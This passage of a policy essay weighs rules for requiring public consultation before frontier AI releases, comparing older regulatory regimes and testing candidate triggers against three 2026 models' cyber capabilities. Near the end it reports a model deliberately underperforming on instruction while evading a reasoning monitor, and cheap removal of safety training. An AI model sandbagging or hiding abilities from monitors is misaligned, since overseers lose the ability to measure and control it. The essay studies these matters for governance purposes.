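3. Over several years, local and national citizens' assemblies consider the main questions, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the text.

Some evidence suggests that the first tier is possible. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. For the second tier, Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* points to Engaged California, a state government platform where people are discussing AI's effects on work with some help from AI.

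Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Users of AI products do not represent humanity, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of many leading models to be more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. It would be hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text, and a few companies would control the models. She regards this tier as an imperfect start that the slower tiers would correct.

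Many people who would bear the risk of a cyberattack do not use a chatbot, which is a further difficulty for release decisions. Landemore's questions are also too general to settle whether a company should publish a particular model next month. They would suit a class consultation, in which people decide which abilities should never be on general sale and which need a fresh discussion first. The constitution would have no legal force, though Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. A release trigger would need a law much sooner.

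### When consultation serves as cover

Sherry Arnstein, an American planning official, argued in 1969 that consulting people without giving them power was a form of tokenism. An AI company could announce that it had listened to 1,000 people in 19 countries and then do what it had already planned. That might be worse than not consulting at all, because critics would find it harder to object.

The record so far partly supports this criticism. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten experiments in public input, writes that the programme never came close to what the company's reach would allow. She describes Meta's forums as one-off pilots. Governments do not inspire much more confidence. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think it likely that their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a consultation.

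A consultation does not have to be binding. OpenAI had a good reason to reject its participants' wish for individually tailored political messages, and it explained that reason. A regulator should also be able to reject a panel's view, and explain why, when the panel underestimates a danger or demands a precaution that would not work.

A consultation is genuine only if the answers could change the decision. Before it begins, the regulator should publish the options still open, including a delay and a more limited release. Afterwards, it should publish the panel's recommendations unedited and explain each rejection. The developer should not be able to set a launch date until it has received the regulator's response. If nobody outside the company can postpone the launch, the organisers should call the exercise opinion research, because the public will not have been consulted on the decision.

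## The triggers compared on real releases

None of the AI triggers now in use leads to public consultation. Several older regimes do better, though only European environmental review guarantees that people get information, time to respond and a reasoned reply.

| Regime | What it measures | When the answer is clear | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental review | Project type and size | Before building | National authority | Assessment, public comment, published reply |
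| US environmental review | Whether effects are "significant" | Only as a prediction | Federal agency | Full study, with comment required only at the start |
| 1970s gene-splicing rules | Ingredients of an experiment | Before the experiment | Scientist, then a committee | Containment; in Cambridge, one review by a citizens' board |
| 2026 gain-of-function policy | Likely result of an experiment | Only as a prediction | Researcher, then institution and funder | Expert review or no federal money |
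| New-ingredient rule for drugs | Whether the active ingredient is new | Before the application | FDA | Advisory meeting, or a written reason for not holding one |
| Emergency-trial rule | Whether patients can consent | From the trial plan | Ethics board and FDA | Community consultation and public notice |
| British mitochondrial law | Whether a treatment alters the DNA of eggs or embryos | Before treatment | Regulator, under a statutory ban | Vote in Parliament; ministers chose to consult |
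| EU crop directive | Breeding technique | Before planting | National authority | Public comment on each trial |
| Compute laws | Operations used in training | By the end of training | Developer; in the EU, also the Commission | Public notice; in the EU, notifying the Commission and testing |
| Company safety policies | Results of danger tests | After training | The company | Extra safeguards |
| US order of June 2026 | Hacking skill | After classified tests | NSA director | Up to 30 days' voluntary government access |
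| Time horizon | Length of task a model completes | Weeks after testing starts | METR | Nothing |
| Research acceleration | Speed of AI progress | Months later | The company | Duties under its own policy |
| Pretraining loss | Skill at predicting text | End of pretraining | The developer | Nothing |

On the four tests, the same regimes score as follows.

| Regime | Clear before release | Tracks the public's stake | Hard to avoid | Rare enough |
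|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental review | Yes | Partly | Partly | Depends on the sizes chosen |
| US environmental review | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 1970s gene-splicing rules | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| 2026 gain-of-function policy | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| New-ingredient rule for drugs | Yes | Partly | By companies, yes; by the FDA, no | Yes |
| Emergency-trial rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
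| British mitochondrial law | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU crop directive | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Compute laws | Yes | No | Partly | Depends on the line |
| Company safety policies | Partly | Yes | No | Only if limited to first crossings |
| US order of June 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Time horizon | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, with fixed steps |
| Research acceleration | No | Yes | No | Yes |
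| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | No | Unpredictable |

Most of the older regimes start with a quick check, so that only a few cases need the full procedure. They name who decides, and the better ones require published reasons, even for a decision against a full review. AI regimes are weakest at publishing reasons, and the White House has not even published what makes a model "covered".

The regimes differ most in what they measure. Size, compute and novelty are easy to check but are weak indicators of harm, and the "significant" effects and dangerous results that matter to everyone are hard to establish in advance. The emergency-trial rule depends on whether a patient can refuse, and the British mitochondrial law on whether a child will inherit the change. Both avoid the trade-off because these facts are easy to check and are also the reason the public has a stake. The nearest equivalent in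 AI is whether a developer plans to publish a model's weights.

They also differ in who makes the first judgement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three arrangements for deciding how widely a model should be available. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but leaves nobody to check them. Legislators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slow and crude. The third option, which Toh and Jain prefer, is an independent body. Virus research supports their preference, because the scientists and funders who made the first judgement there had incentives to be optimistic.

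### Four candidate rules

A consultation law could use any of these rules:

- Under a compute rule, the developer consults the public before releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training.
- Under a first-crossing rule, consultation is compulsory before the first release, by any developer, of a model that reaches a danger threshold on a published list. Each threshold counts once for models on a developer's own servers and once for downloadable weights.
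- Under a multiple rule, consultation is compulsory when the longest time horizon in the industry has quadrupled since the last consultation. A law could use a different multiple or a general capability index.
- Under a combined rule, a regulator screens every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and every model trained on the output of one. If a screened model is the first to reach a listed threshold, the regulator holds a class consultation before general release, and vetted partners can use the model in the meantime. For later models at the same threshold, the developer only has to publish its test results and safeguards.

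Toh and Jain would similarly use compute to set a minimum level of caution and use danger tests to decide which models are too risky for open access.

Suppose the rules took effect at the start of 2026 with two cyber thresholds on the list. A model reaches the network threshold if, without human help, it completes a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network at least once in ten attempts. The hardened-target threshold is the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety policy, which covers attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

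### Three releases from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage company systems. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, outside partners paid $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, after up to $100 million in free use.

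Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges in a standard test on every attempt. It was also the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for improving AI itself. In tests against a well-protected browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

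Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July. It published the weights on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Between those dates, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

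### Which rules the three models would have met

| Rule | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Almost certainly met, but no public figure | Almost certainly met, but no public figure | Cannot be determined |
| First crossing | Network threshold met, public on 7 April | Hardened-target threshold met, public on 1 September, but perhaps not first | Network threshold apparently met for downloadable weights, public on 23 July |
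| Multiple | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Almost certainly not met |
| Combined | Class consultation before general sale | Class consultation, unless an earlier model had reached the threshold | Class consultation, if the model passed the compute filter |

**Compute.** Neither company's system card gives a training-compute figure. More than 30 models had probably passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by mid-2025, so both American models almost certainly did too. K3 is harder to judge because it uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot would have needed about 33 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold if K3 used 50 billion parameters per token, or about 17 trillion if it used 100 billion. A regulator with access to the companies' records could apply this rule before release, but the public could not check the result.

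The first-crossing rule gives the clearest answers, but it can be hard to establish which model crossed a threshold first. OpenAI judged Astra against its own definition of Critical. Nobody has published a judgement of Mythos Preview against that definition, although Mythos had already found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If Mythos met the definition in April, the rule would not have required a consultation on Astra. The law would therefore need one set of tests for every company, run by someone other than the companies.

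The public learned only two days before Astra's release that it had reached the threshold, and only four days before K3's weights came out that K3 had completed the network attack. Both gaps are far too short for a consultation, but the companies may have known earlier. OpenAI had suspected for some time that Astra might be Critical, and had already delayed parts of its release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A citizens' panel could have met during those weeks without adding much to the delay. It might have discussed, for example, whether Astra was ready for general sale when, in OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks.

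**Multiples.** The multiple rule fails because its next step would be 48 hours, and METR could not reliably measure Mythos Preview above 16 hours. A capability index does not help much. Anthropic calculated that its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on which earlier model it treated as the turning point. A law that required consultation when the pace of progress doubled would therefore have applied under some choices of turning point and not others.

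The size of an increase can also depend on the measure. British government testers found that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve competition mathematics problems that take people up to about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. That is more than an eightfold increase, though the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. On a test marked out of 100, by contrast, no model can score four times as high as one that scores above 25. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, was only about three times K3's 32%, and different testers evaluated the two models.

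The combined rule does best on these cases, but they show two faults in it. First, K3 might not have been screened because it might have fallen below the compute line, even though government tests showed that it could attack a network. The regulator should therefore be able to call in any model, as the European Commission can. Second, the consultation on downloadable weights would have started too late, since K3's weights came out less than four months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had completed a similar attack. The regulator should consult on both hosted and downloadable release as soon as the first hosted model reaches a threshold, because a downloadable one is likely to follow.

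With that change, a 90-day consultation starting on 7 April would have ended on 6 July. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Fable models, which have extra safeguards, to bring Mythos-level abilities to more people. Fable was on general sale by 12 June, so the consultation would have delayed it by at least 24 days. The consultation would also have ended three weeks before Moonshot published K3's weights, though a British or American regulator could not have made a company in Beijing wait for it.

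In October the Chinese government invited comments on draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is closer to a class consultation on dangerous AI abilities than anything Moonshot's American competitors have faced before a release.

Moonshot also showed that a developer can respond to a danger without being told to. When it introduced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data so as not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. The weights were out by late November, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*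 (People's Daily, 2026). A consultation law that encouraged more companies to remove dangerous abilities would be working well even if it led to fewer consultations.

### When consultation is worth the delay

The choice can be written as a simple calculation. Consultation is worthwhile if:

p × B > C

Here p is the chance that consultation changes the decision, B is the benefit of the change, and C is the loss from the delay. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

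Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will cause an average of $50 million a month in harm that a better decision would prevent. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer notices the problem and withdraws the model after two months, so B is $100 million. If the weights are downloadable, criminals can use their copies for two years, so B is $1.2 billion. Each month of waiting costs $20 million in lost benefits, so C is $60 million for a 90-day consultation and $14 million for a three-week one.

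Dividing C by B gives the smallest chance of changing the decision that would justify the wait.

| Form of release | Benefit of a better decision | 90-day wait | Three-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | $100 million | 60% | 14% |
| Downloadable weights | $1.2 billion | 5% | About 1% |

Few consultations have a 60% chance of changing a decision, so a long wait for the hosted model would be hard to justify. The same wait for the downloadable model would be worthwhile even if only 1 in 20 consultations changed a decision. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but a mistake lasts longer when the model can be downloaded.

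Competition reduces the benefit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that the best downloadable models now trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Estimates vary with the test. CAISI, the American institute, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. If an equally dangerous downloadable model would appear in six months anyway, preventing this release would avoid only six months of harm. B falls to $300 million, and the 90-day consultation needs a 20% chance of changing the decision.

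A class consultation has the opposite effect, because one wait can improve many decisions. If its result applied to ten hosted models, each as harmful as the one in the example, B would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and a 90-day wait would be worthwhile with at least a 6% chance of success. This overstates the advantage, because each later model would probably add less harm than the first, but it shows why the combined rule does not require a new consultation for every model.

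The calculation can also be applied to real releases. Consulting before Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview would have delayed repairs and probably changed little, since Anthropic had already decided against general sale. For K3, the possible benefit was large, but p was close to zero for any government outside China.

Nobody can estimate p or B accurately for a real model, and an official who wanted to avoid consultation could choose figures that ruled it out. Using the calculation when writing the law would be safer than repeating it for each release. The comparison between hosted and downloadable models holds across a wide range of figures, so a law could reasonably set a longer consultation for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

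Some people will reject the calculation altogether because they believe bystanders have a right to a say before someone exposes them to a serious risk, even when their answer is unlikely to change anything. That argument is strongest for the few releases that could kill many people, and it is a reason to consult in close cases. It is a weaker reason to delay a useful model for months when a shorter process would give people the same say.

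### A gradual rise

Suppose five successive models complete the network attack in 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 of ten attempts. None improves dramatically on the one before, so a rule triggered only by a sudden leap might never apply. The combined rule works better here because it has a fixed threshold, which the second model crosses however small its improvement over the first.

OpenAI's record in 2026 was similar. In February it released the first model it rated High for cyberattacks, and it strengthened its safeguards with each launch until Astra reached Critical in September. If both levels had been on the list, and no other company had reached them first, the combined rule would have required two consultations in about seven months and public notices for the launches in between.

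A model can still cross or miss a threshold by luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about a third of the time, but would fail all of 30 attempts only about 4% of the time. AISI paid roughly $85 for each long network test of two recent Claude models, so 30 attempts would cost about $2,550, very little compared with the cost of a consultation. A law should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

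Danger can also grow between thresholds. The fifth model succeeds seven times as often as the second, but the public would receive only notices about it. A threshold for reliable success, such as seven attempts in ten, would help, as would an expiry date on each permission.

The list also needs a threshold that existing models have not reached. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use those tasks to show that a model is below the danger level. According to METR, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A consultation law could require the regulator to do the same and to add a harder threshold whenever a model reaches the highest one on the list.

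### An ability discovered after release

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a program, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard supporting software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take a skilled person about eight hours, and a 300-fold one about 40. Changing the supporting software therefore took the same model from just below the eight-hour level to well above the 40-hour one.

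OpenAI also warns that its test results are only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and a model might hide an ability. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. Astra did this only when instructed, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did so unprompted.

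A rule that applies only before release would miss all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each finding from an outside audit should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. The same remedy would suit consultation.

For example, a regulator might clear a hosted model because it could not complete the network attack with the tools available in July. If a researcher showed in October that it could do so with a new tool, the clearance would lapse, and the developer would have to tell the regulator within, say, three days. The developer could keep selling the model for ordinary work while limiting cyber requests to vetted users, and the regulator would hold a short consultation on whether to lift the limit. If the regulator had already consulted the public on models with that ability, the developer would only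 have to meet the agreed conditions and publish a notice.

None of this works for downloadable weights, so the regulator would have to test them before release with more attempts and better tools than an ordinary user would have. It should also test versions with the safeguards removed, which can be cheap to make. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after the weights are out, a public consultation can no longer influence that release. It could cover only how to protect likely targets and whether to allow the next model's weights to be published.
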